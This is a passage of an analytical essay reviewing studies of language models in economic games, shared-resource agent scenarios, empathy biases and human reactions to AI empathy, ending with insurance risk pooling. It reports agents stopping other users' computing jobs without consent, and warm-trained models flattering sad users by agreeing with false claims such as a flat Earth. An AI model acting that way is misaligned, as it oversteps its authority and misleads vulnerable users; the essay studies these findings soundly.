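Economists usually study values by giving people something to lose. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to a partner who has nothing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gives the model 100 points in this game. In the study's public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and decide how much to put into a common pot. Suppose the pot doubles and the players share it equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 200 points. If one keeps everything and the other three contribute everything, the pot grows from 300 to 600 points and each player gets 150, so the free-rider ends up with 250 and the others with 150.

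*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares ten models' offers in the dictator game with their offers in the ultimatum game, where the partner can refuse and leave both players with nothing. Only five models offered more when the partner could refuse. Four were consistently more generous than people. A model that makes the same offer in both games might be following a rule of fairness, or it might have failed to distinguish between the games.

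Imitation of people does not explain these results well. Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans* found that giving in earlier dictator games varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, without a clear pattern. Assigning a model a human identity did not make it give as people do.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, which the models played for ten rounds. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Three of the models behaved very differently:

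| Model | Overall cooperation | Final round | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a single round, and 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a longer game. The partner can no longer retaliate after the last round, so Affonso reads Gemini's sudden defection as a sign that its earlier cooperation was strategic, and Claude's continued cooperation as a sign that cooperation may be a value in its own right. Affonso adds that Claude may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

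The table suggests an even simpler explanation, that Claude mostly copied its partner's last move. In this part of the experiment, its partners were programs with fixed strategies. If they cooperated in about 59 per cent of ninth rounds, and Claude copied them at the rates in the table, it would cooperate in 57 per cent of tenth rounds. A one-round game would distinguish these explanations, because it has no earlier move to copy and no later round to influence.

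Cooperation rates also changed a lot between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Cooperation was more closely associated with a model's developer than with its size or reasoning ability, which suggests tendencies formed in each company's training. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. But in Affonso's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 to 40 per cent of the time both with and without extended reasoning.

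All these games are limited because a model can't spend its points outside the game. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a player with 10 points sees somebody divide 30 points with another person, and can give up as many as 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study concludes that models put emotion before cost when they enforce fairness. But the points are only numbers in a prompt. Giving them up would mean more if they were computing time that the model needed to finish a task.

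### The solidarity game

*An Experimental Solidarity Game* (Selten and Ockenfels, 1995) describes a game closer to the tenants' union, because any player may turn out to need help. In the experiment, 120 people played in groups of three. Each person had a two-thirds chance of winning 10 German marks, independently of the others, and otherwise won nothing. Before the draw, everyone had to decide how much they would give if they won and one other player lost, and how much they would give each loser if both others lost. Nobody could trace the gifts to a particular person.

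Suppose a player promises 3 marks to a single loser or 1.50 marks to each of two. If she wins, there is a four in nine chance that exactly one of the others has lost and a one in nine chance that both have. If one has lost and the other winner made the same promise, the loser gets 6 marks and each winner keeps 7. If both have lost, she still keeps 7 marks, but each loser gets only 1.50.

Most players promised substantial gifts, and the most common type, 36 per cent of them, gave the same total to one loser as to two. Eberlein and Przemeck explain in *Solidarity and Performance Differences* (2006) that these players seem to decide first how much to keep and then divide the rest, however many people need it. Selten and Ockenfels found this hard to explain as altruism, since someone concerned with the losers' welfare would normally take their number into account. Players who gave more also expected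 others to give more.

People may give because they think others would have done the same for them. Eberlein and Przemeck call this motive implicit reciprocity, because nobody can return a gift. But they also cite a later experiment by Büchner and colleagues, in which people knew they had won before they chose their gifts. Implicit reciprocity did not influence giving in that experiment.

No published study seems to have run the solidarity game on language models. It would be a useful test because the human pattern, giving the same total to one loser as to two, is distinctive. A model that showed this pattern when it read the original instructions might be imitating human players or recalling the published results. Researchers could then disguise the game, for example as three software agents that each risk losing their computing budget overnight. If the pattern disappeared, that would suggest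 the model had been recalling the results. If the model instead gave a larger total to two losers than to one under both descriptions, its behaviour would look more like concern for the losers.

If training affected how much models give in solidarity games, that would not show that they lack values. *Types and patterns* (Ockenfels and Weimann, 1999) reports public goods and solidarity games played in both parts of Germany, in which eastern participants behaved significantly more selfishly than western ones. Even if the difference came from the societies they had grown up in, we would not say that the westerners' generosity was only a habit.

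### A separate agent for every user

The games above give a model its own points, but in practice an agent usually spends someone else's resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when several people's agents share a resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In some runs, one coordinator served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another.

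In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight, but their shared computing budget was too small to run them all. Groups with separate Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. When the separate agents could not communicate, the groups' scores fell to 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

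This gap seems to come more from the lack of an agent responsible for setting priorities than from selfishness. As groups of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Once they told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

In another setting, urgent patients' agents had to get appointments at a fully booked clinic. A run succeeded only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases and a coordinator in 84.3 per cent. The separate agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day rather than move someone's routine appointment. When the researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on what they heard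 from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95.3 per cent. A few sentences were enough to change the agents' reluctance to move a routine appointment, so it was probably a default habit.

AI assistants that arranged group meals and trips had a different problem. In each group, one user made a request, such as eating early because of medication. The assistant placing the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working text before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5 per cent succeeded by chance. Blocking the order until the assistant had read its messages raised this to 73.1 per cent. An assistant can't be considerate about a request it hasn't seen, so these failures are weak evidence about its values.

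The models differed in how they treated other users' work. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another copy of Sonnet 5 judged whether the users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so leaving other users' jobs alone may have lowered an agent's score.

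That makes Opus 5's restraint one of the better candidates for a value in these experiments, but it could also be a trained caution about touching anything that belongs to someone else. Researchers could test this by letting another user's job go wrong and waste that user's budget. An agent that gave weight to the other user's interests would at least send a warning, while one that was only cautious would leave the job running.

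The results give the tenants' union a reason to keep one agent for all its members. If each tenant had a separate agent, several agents might ask the same two volunteers to attend different hearings on the same morning, even if each agent served its tenant faithfully.

### Empathy for one's own group

People tend to empathise more with members of their own group. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tests whether models reproduce this tendency. The study used 6,050 short accounts in which people described an event and the emotion it had caused, such as sadness at being rejected for jobs. The prompt assigned identities, such as "a white person", to both the model and the writer, and asked how strongly the writer had felt the emotion, from 0 to 100. Only the identities changed, so any difference in the ratings had to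 come from them.

The researchers defined the empathy gap as the average rating for writers from the model's assigned group minus the average for writers from other groups, in standard deviations. Across all the tests, the gap averaged 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. For nationality, Llama-3.1-8B's gap under the standard prompt was 2.40, or about 29 points on the 100-point scale. All four models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

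This looks mostly like imitation. When Hou and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to keep strictly to its assigned identity, its gap for nationality grew from 2.40 to 3.78. The lowest ratings came when the model played a person from Palestine and the writer was from Israel, which suggests that it was drawing on what it had learned about the conflict. The model may have been following its instructions, since it had to answer as a member of a group, and members of groups often underestimate what outsiders feel.

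Llama-3.1-70B showed the reverse pattern for religion. It rated the emotions of people from its assigned group slightly lower than those of others, and stricter instructions widened the gap. So either learning from human text doesn't inevitably produce the in-group bias, or later training can suppress it.

The task also measures only cognitive empathy, because the model did not have to do anything for the writer. A benefits office would need to know whether its chatbot helps some applicants less than others when the chatbot has not been assigned an identity. To test this, researchers could send the same message under names that suggest different backgrounds and count how often the chatbot mentions an emergency payment or offers to fill in the form. Inzlicht and colleagues' informal trials, in which ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups, came closer to this situation but measured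 only the empathy expressed. If a chatbot were equally warm to every group but helped some less, its equal warmth would only be a matter of style.

### The price of warmth

Developers often train chatbots to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how this affects their answers. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

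The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. These averages are smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. However, many of the original error rates were low, so the average relative increase was about 60 per cent.

The gap depended on what else the user wrote:

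| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.43 points |
| Question, and the user is sad | 11.9 points |
| Question, and the user admires or defers to the model | 5.24 points |
| Question, and the user states a false belief | 11 points |

In the paper's example, a user writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model responds that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model responds with sympathy and agrees that it is flat. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026) gives a more dangerous case. Most models answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

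Several checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the errors. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the difference only to 6.99 points. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Instructing models to be warm had a similar effect to training them to be warm, but it was weaker and less consistent.

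The warm models did not seem to have lost much knowledge. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests about as often. But they gave correct answers less often in conversation. If the original models had valued telling users the truth, that value was weak enough for training on a few thousand friendlier replies to override it.

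The new behaviour is a trained habit, but imitation may explain why it took this form. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften or hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. A model that learns to sound like a kind friend may therefore also learn to agree the way some kind friends do. Adding the "loving" vector to Claude had a similar effect.

Neither explanation is easy to reconcile with concern for the user, which would give the model more reason to correct a sad user's false belief about heart attacks. The tenant might similarly write that she feels hopeless and is sure she can ignore the court date. A warm model might tell her that her feelings make complete sense without telling her that she is wrong about the court date.

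Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Researchers could also use such examples as a test, by training a model only on medical ones and seeing whether it corrects a frightened tenant who is wrong about the law. If it agreed with her, it would have learned only how to talk to patients. If it corrected her kindly, they could then tell it that users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and see whether it still corrected her.

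## How people respond to machine empathy

A high rating for a kind message shows only that the rater liked the words. Suppose the chatbot and a volunteer each reply to the tenant's late-night message. Researchers could ask a stranger which reply is more compassionate. They could show the tenant the chatbot's reply and tell her that the volunteer wrote it. They could let her choose beforehand whom to hear from, or follow her for a month to see whether she feels less alone. Studies have used all four methods, and the results do not consistently favour either chatbots or people.

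### Strangers rating the replies

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered for free on a Reddit forum, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals compared the replies without knowing who had written them, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6 per cent of 585 comparisons, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). The professionals judged 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'.

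In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) looked for the reasons in 65 of these exchanges. Eleven research assistants, who had been told nothing about chatbots, scored the replies on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated the doctors' replies as much more hurried than ChatGPT's (2.42 against 1.11), and found more reassurance and more signs of listening in ChatGPT's.

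The averages can hide good replies from doctors. A 28-year-old man had read that people with his suspected heart defect live to 35 on average if it isn't treated in infancy. The doctor told him "YOU are not a statistic" and explained that the figure covered only people who never get treatment. ChatGPT called his anxiety understandable, described the condition and suggested he might also see a mental health professional. The doctor's reply arguably did more to address what had frightened him.

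Doctors answering strangers in their spare time are also a fairly weak comparison group. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4 with stronger groups, including five volunteers from a crisis helpline in Toronto. Across four experiments, 556 people rated replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. On a five-point scale of compassion, raters scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher than the helpline volunteers' when they did not know who had written each reply, and 0.38 points higher when they did.

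The helpline had trained its volunteers to talk on the telephone, though, and their written replies scored no better than those of five ordinary people the researchers had picked for their compassionate writing. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 wrote better short messages than these volunteers, but not who would be better on a call.

Mark Thornton, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, compares the chatbot's success to that of a crowd guessing an animal's weight at a livestock fair. The average guess beats most individual guesses because the errors cancel out. A model trained on many people's writing may likewise avoid the clumsy remarks any one of them might make. Thornton concludes that readers are getting a synthesis of human empathy.

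Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with clinicians, and pooled the 13 with usable data. They used the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the ratings:

*d* = (average for chatbot − average for clinicians) / standard deviation

The pooled result was 0.87, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. If the ratings follow a normal curve, the chance that a randomly chosen chatbot reply outscores a randomly chosen clinician's is Φ(*d* / √2), which here is 73 per cent. The same formula shows how much the individual studies differed:

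| Questions about | *d* | Chance that the chatbot's reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | −0.99 | 24% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.15 | 54% |
| General health, on Reddit | 1.91 | 91% |
| Patients' complaints | 2.08 | 93% |
| All 13 studies | 0.87 | 73% |

The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular clinic. Fourteen of the 15 studies also used unvalidated measures, usually a single question about how empathic the reply was. The exception, the multiple sclerosis study, used an established ten-question scale and found the smallest advantage of any study that favoured ChatGPT. One study cannot show that better measurement would shrink the effect everywhere, but it is a reason for caution about the larger figures.

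All the raters judged written text, and none was the patient who had asked the question. Length probably also raised the chatbots' empathy ratings. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies seemed more empathic than the clinicians' replies, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from the clinicians'. According to the University of Leicester article on the review, none of the studies measured harm, such as a missed warning sign.

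A newer meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), found a similar difference of 1.02, but it pooled only four studies, and the interval ran from 0.44 to 1.60. Its search ended in March 2025, so neither review covers the models people use now.

### The same words under another name

Ruben and colleagues also tested what happens when readers are wrong about the author. They showed each of 1,454 people one question and one reply, asked them to imagine being the patient, and told some of them the truth about who had written the reply and others the opposite. The average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

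| | Told that a doctor wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

With the same label, ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the doctors'. Labeling a reply as written by a doctor rather than a chatbot added about a third of a point to ChatGPT's replies and a quarter of a point to the doctors'. ChatGPT's replies scored highest when labeled as a doctor's, but a clinic could not honestly present them that way.

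Even the modest effect of the label may be an overestimate. Ruben and colleagues excluded everyone who could not say afterwards who the supposed author was, which left 978 people who had seen the doctor label but only 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If the two groups started out equal in size, this removed about 60 per cent of the chatbot group and 20 per cent of the doctor group. The people who remembered the chatbot label may have been the ones it bothered, which would inflate the measured effect.

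Yin, Jia and Wakslak used a similar design in 2024, with people who described a difficult situation of their own. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human-written ones, but labelling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were true. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, and in the one by Ruben and colleagues, AI replies still did better than human ones under true labels. The quality of the human replies may explain part of this difference. People may also care more about who wrote the reply when the trouble is their own than when they are imagining a stranger's.

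*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of label experiments, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, including those labeled as human, so differences in the text could not explain the results. In one study, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they were told came from either an AI or another participant. Those who believed a human had replied found the response more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

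Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports that the original study found an effect of *d* = 0.34 among 725 people. By the formula above, about 60 per cent of the time, someone who thinks a human wrote the message would rate it higher than someone who thinks an AI wrote it. Zhao repeated the study as a class project, with a newer model, and found a larger effect of *d* = 0.47 among 272 people.

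A general dislike of AI, which people also show towards its advice on dating or public policy, might explain part of the effect. In Ruben and colleagues' results, the chatbot label lowered ratings of trust and quality as well as empathy. But a general dislike should affect all kinds of empathic message about equally, and the label's effect depended on the kind of message. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a test in which Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that stressed understanding, shared feeling or concern. The label made almost no difference to the replies that stressed understanding, but it mattered for those that claimed to share the person's feelings or to care.

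Readers thus seem to largely agree with the philosophers who grant machines cognitive empathy but no other kind. If a machine really has no feelings to share, readers who discount "I feel your pain" when they learn that a machine wrote it are responding sensibly to new information, so it would be a mistake to call the whole effect a bias.

Rubin and colleagues also found that participants valued a supposedly human-written reply less when they suspected, without any prompting, that the writer had used AI. Zhao looked for the same pattern and did not find a significant one, though the sample was much smaller.

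### Choosing whom to hear from

In all these experiments, researchers decided who would reply, but Wenger and colleagues let people choose and told them the truth about the source. In the first two of their four studies, participants imagined a misfortune, such as arriving to visit their father and learning he had just died. They then picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it. They did this 20 times. In the last study, people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, knowing they would receive real replies to two of them.

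| Situations | People | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined troubles, adults online | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined troubles, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Imagined good and bad events, students | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Own experiences, adults online | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". People rated empathy on a seven-point scale, and the first study averaged those ratings with ratings of how comforted and connected people felt.

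People prefer the human deck, but only mildly. Someone who picks it 57 per cent of the time still picks the AI deck in more than eight of 20 rounds, perhaps out of curiosity. In the second study, students differed from one another little more than they would by chance, so there was little sign that some strongly preferred humans and others machines. The differences were steadier when people wrote about their own lives. About 48 per cent then chose the human most of the time, 26 per cent chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly.

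The ratings also need careful interpretation because people rated only the replies they had asked for. If someone chooses the AI for a problem at work and a human for a bereavement, their ratings compare replies to different kinds of problems. The AI's replies could score higher partly because people choose it when a decent paragraph is all they want. Researchers could test this by randomly overriding some of the choices.

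The third study shows most clearly how choosing differs from rating, because Wenger and colleagues reused replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues. In the earlier experiment with helpline volunteers, people who knew who had written each reply read both and judged the AI's better 62 per cent of the time. In the later one, students had to say whose reply they wanted before reading it, and they chose the human 62 per cent of the time. The students were deciding whom to bring their trouble to rather than comparing two pieces of writing, and a person can want to hear from a human while thinking that an AI writes better replies.

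Rubin and colleagues offered people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many people waited for the human, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *Study*, some were willing to wait for days. Some chose to wait for a human who would read what they had written but not reply.

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review this research in *AI-Generated Empathy* and describe the same three findings: people rate AI's words more highly, rate them lower when they are labelled as AI's, and still prefer empathy from other people. Perry and Inzlicht, who both co-wrote the review, disagree about how much an AI's empathy is worth, which makes their agreement on the findings more convincing.

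### What a human source adds

If Perry is right that people value human empathy for the effort behind it, they should see more effort in human replies. But in all four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants saw more effort in the AI's replies, by between 0.23 and 0.78 points on a five-point scale. Some participants may have judged the AI's reply as if a person had written it, since a long and careful message would have taken a person some time. Others may never have considered that the message took the machine almost no effort.

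Effort did seem to matter more when it came from a human. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. This gives Perry some support, but people who like a message may rate it highly on everything, so the correlation is weak evidence that effort itself made the reply seem empathic. Perry has since reported experiments that varied the effort of both the person telling the story and the person responding, and perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support there too.

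According to *Empathy as a predictive signal*, empathy shows who will stand by us later. The experiments are an unusually hard test of this claim because the human was a research assistant or a paid stranger whom the participant would never meet, and whose kindness predicts almost nothing about who will help next month. If people still prefer a human, either they are applying a habit formed among friends or they want something from empathy besides a sign of future help. The experiments may also underestimate how much people would prefer a friend. Cameron, one of Wenger's co-authors, says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that he might accept less skilled empathy from somebody he knows well.

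The quality of the reply can hardly explain why some people waited for a human who would only read their story, since they got no reply. They knew that somebody had spent time on their story and could take it in as another person, which is close to what Kreitmair calls recognition. People who waited for a reply told Rubin and colleagues that they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely.

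People can form those expectations long before they try a chatbot. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study of transplant patients and the people who support them, 26 of 36 participants considered empathy uniquely human. Someone who believes this will probably choose the human deck regardless of what the other deck contains. The belief might change with experience.

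### Is the preference fading?

The few available comparisons show no decline in the preference for human empathy. Cameron says that people who use AI often were no more willing than others to choose empathy from it. Zhao's replication, run late in 2025, found a label effect at least as large as the original, although the participants were older on average. In Wenger and colleagues' two online samples, participants chose humans 57 and 58 per cent of the time, but the tasks differed and the studies were close together in time. None of these is a trend study, which would have to ask similar people the same question every year. Wenger and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI make people less averse to its advice.

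Meanwhile, the Association for Psychological Science reports surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults, and 13 per cent of adolescents, had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. This use does not show that people prefer AI to a human. The experiments offered a willing human for free, but the tenant has nobody to ring at two in the morning. Wenger suggests that AI's empathy may be most valuable when people do not have that choice.

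If people suspect their friends of writing messages with chatbots, labeling a message as human-written will matter less, even to those who still prefer humans. The gap between human and AI labels in experiments would then shrink. This would look like growing acceptance of machine empathy, even though people had only stopped trusting the label.

### Weeks with a chatbot

Researchers cannot tell from a single reply whether regular chatbot use makes people less lonely or draws them away from others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

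The researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so that finding may mean that loneliness led people to use it more. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial also could not show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the Therabot group. Since the other group got nothing, the improvement could have come from Therabot's exercises, from regular attention to one's problems or from the chatbot's empathic manner. To measure what the empathy contributes, a trial could give everyone the same exercises and make the program warm for half of them and matter-of-fact for the rest.

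Therapy chatbots may not lack empathy. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports on a study in which researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot showed a lot of empathy but had trouble adapting cognitive behavioural therapy techniques to the individual.

People who use a chatbot for months may become attached to it, but researchers use the word "attached" loosely. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo that compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots against the stricter definition in attachment theory. In that theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for facing the world, and suffers when they are apart.

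If the tenant opens the chatbot whenever her landlord sends a letter, she is using it as a haven in distress. If knowing it was there gave her the courage to go to the hearing, she would be using it as a secure base. The review concludes that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the 12 studies do not establish attachment in this full sense or a distinct addiction. Frequent use would count as addiction only if the tenant also lost control of the habit, let it crowd out the rest of her life or carried on although it was harming her.

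The review's authors had lost the records of their original search and do not claim to have found every study. The studies also tend to sample people who chose to use these products. In a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90 per cent said they were lonely and 90 per cent felt at least moderate support from it. Even if accurate, these figures do not show whether Replika made anybody more or less lonely. Students who had tried it and found it useless would have had little reason to be in the sample.

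The same problem affects claims about other relationships. Zhao mentions earlier research in which people who interacted with companions on Character.AI had lower well-being, but points out that it found only a correlation. Psychologists still have plausible reasons to worry. Desmond Ong, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, fears "emotional offloading", in which people who always take their troubles to an AI never learn to handle them. Loneliness also prompts people to seek company, and a chatbot that relieves it immediately could weaken that motivation.

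Machines could also encourage contact and empathy between people. ElliQ, a social robot for older adults, prompts its users to get in touch with people they love. In one study that Ong cites, volunteers on a mental health platform wrote replies with suggestions from an AI, and these often seemed more empathic than replies people wrote alone.

A trial could test this difference by giving half of a group of lonely people a chatbot that only comforts them, and the other half one that also suggests whom they might call. After three months, researchers would count the participants' visits and phone calls and ask how lonely they felt. A tenant with the first chatbot might sleep better after each conversation but never mention the eviction to anyone in the union, so its members wouldn't know to come to her hearing.

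## Automated systems and solidarity in insurance and at work

Like chatbots, programs that set insurance premiums or plan work shifts can come between people and change how they relate to one another, even without producing sympathetic language. A company only has to predict something about each person, such as how likely they are to fall ill, and charge or manage them accordingly.

### One hundred people and one premium

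Suppose that 100 people each want insurance against a loss of 10,000 in the coming year. Ten of them have a chronic illness that makes the loss much more likely. If we ignore the insurer's own costs and profit, it can charge everyone the same or price each person individually:

| | 90 people at lower risk | 10 people at higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss | 5% | 55% |
| Expected cost | 500 | 5,500 |
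| Premium if everyone pays the same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Premium if priced individually | 500 | 5,500 |

The insurer collects 100,000 either way. With a single premium, the 90 people at lower risk each pay 500 more than their expected cost. The extra 45,000 lowers the premium of each of the ten people at higher risk by 4,500.

Individual pricing based on better prediction ends this subsidy, but the 90 still share the cost of one another's bad luck. In an average year four or five of them suffer the loss, and the others' premiums pay for it. Risk pooling, in which people pay similar premiums although their costs differ or will turn out to differ, can therefore involve both sharing luck among people who face the same risk and subsidising people known to face a higher one.

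A standard formula shows how much sharing is left:

Var(*X*) = Var(E[*X* | *g*]) + E[Var(*X* | *g*)]

Here *X* is a person's cost for the year and *g* is their risk group. The first term on the right measures how much expected costs differ between groups, and the second measures luck within groups. In the example, differences between groups account for 2.25 million of the total 9 million, and luck accounts for the other 6.75 million. Under individual pricing, people bear a quarter of the variation themselves and still share the rest.

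But what counts as luck depends on what the insurer knows. Suppose data from smartwatches let it divide the 90 into 60 people with an expected cost of 200 and 30 with an expected cost of 1,100. If it keeps charging them all 500, the 60 are now subsidising the 30, although nobody's health has changed and all 90 seemed to be sharing luck the day before. An insurer that could foresee every loss would charge each person either 10,000 or nothing, leaving no risk to share.

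In *Speech van Hanzo van Beusekom*, van Beusekom (2026) warned the Dutch insurers' association of this outcome on behalf of AFM, the country's financial markets regulator, saying that if insurers individualise everything, they end up sharing nothing. The example is still far from that point, because the smartwatch data raise the predictable part of the variation only from 25 to about 27 per cent. The trade body Insurance Europe (2025) goes further and denies that risk-based prices undermine pooling at all, since insurers have always put people with different risks in the same pool. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing would be shared, but it does not help the ten people whose premium has risen from 1,000 to 5,500.

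The Geneva Association (2022), the insurance industry's think tank, points out that pricing by small groups can also make premiums less stable. If the insurer estimated the ten people's costs from last year's claims alone, their premium would be 7,000 after seven losses and 4,000 after four.

### The case for individual pricing

Individual pricing is based on actuarial fairness, which *That's Not Fair* (Chalkias, 2025) describes as setting premiums in proportion to each individual's risk. The 90 can reasonably ask why they should pay double their expected cost. Some of them may be poorer than some of the ten, and a flat premium charges a cleaner the same 500 as a surgeon. A government that wanted to help the ten could raise the money through taxes based on income.

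A single insurer also cannot keep the subsidy going for long if its competitors price individually. Suppose a rival offers the lower-risk people a policy for 600 and half of them switch. The first insurer now needs

(45 × 500 + 10 × 5,500) / 55 ≈ 1,409

from everyone who stays, so more of the healthy leave. Once all 90 have gone, the ten pay 5,500 anyway. A voluntary subsidy therefore needs members who stay when they could pay less elsewhere, much like tenants who refuse a separate settlement. Otherwise the law has to require everyone to take part.

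Van Beusekom acknowledges that individual pricing has other advantages. Insurers can reward careful driving with lower premiums, and finer data can make some groups easier to insure. Taxi drivers in rural Drenthe, for example, need not pay for reckless ones in Amsterdam. This argument works best for risks that people can reduce. Drivers may brake earlier in response to a higher premium, but people can't change the genes they inherited.

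The timing of the prediction also matters. Before anyone knows who will be ill, each of the 100 people has a one in ten chance of being in the higher-risk group, so everyone's expected cost is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 5,500 = 1,000. Even a selfish person could happily agree to the single premium at that stage. After the prediction, the 90 know they are not in the higher-risk group, and only solidarity or a law gives them a reason to keep paying 1,000. A better predictive model can thus make insurance that people would have bought out of self-interest depend on their willingness to help one another.

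### How far insurers have gone

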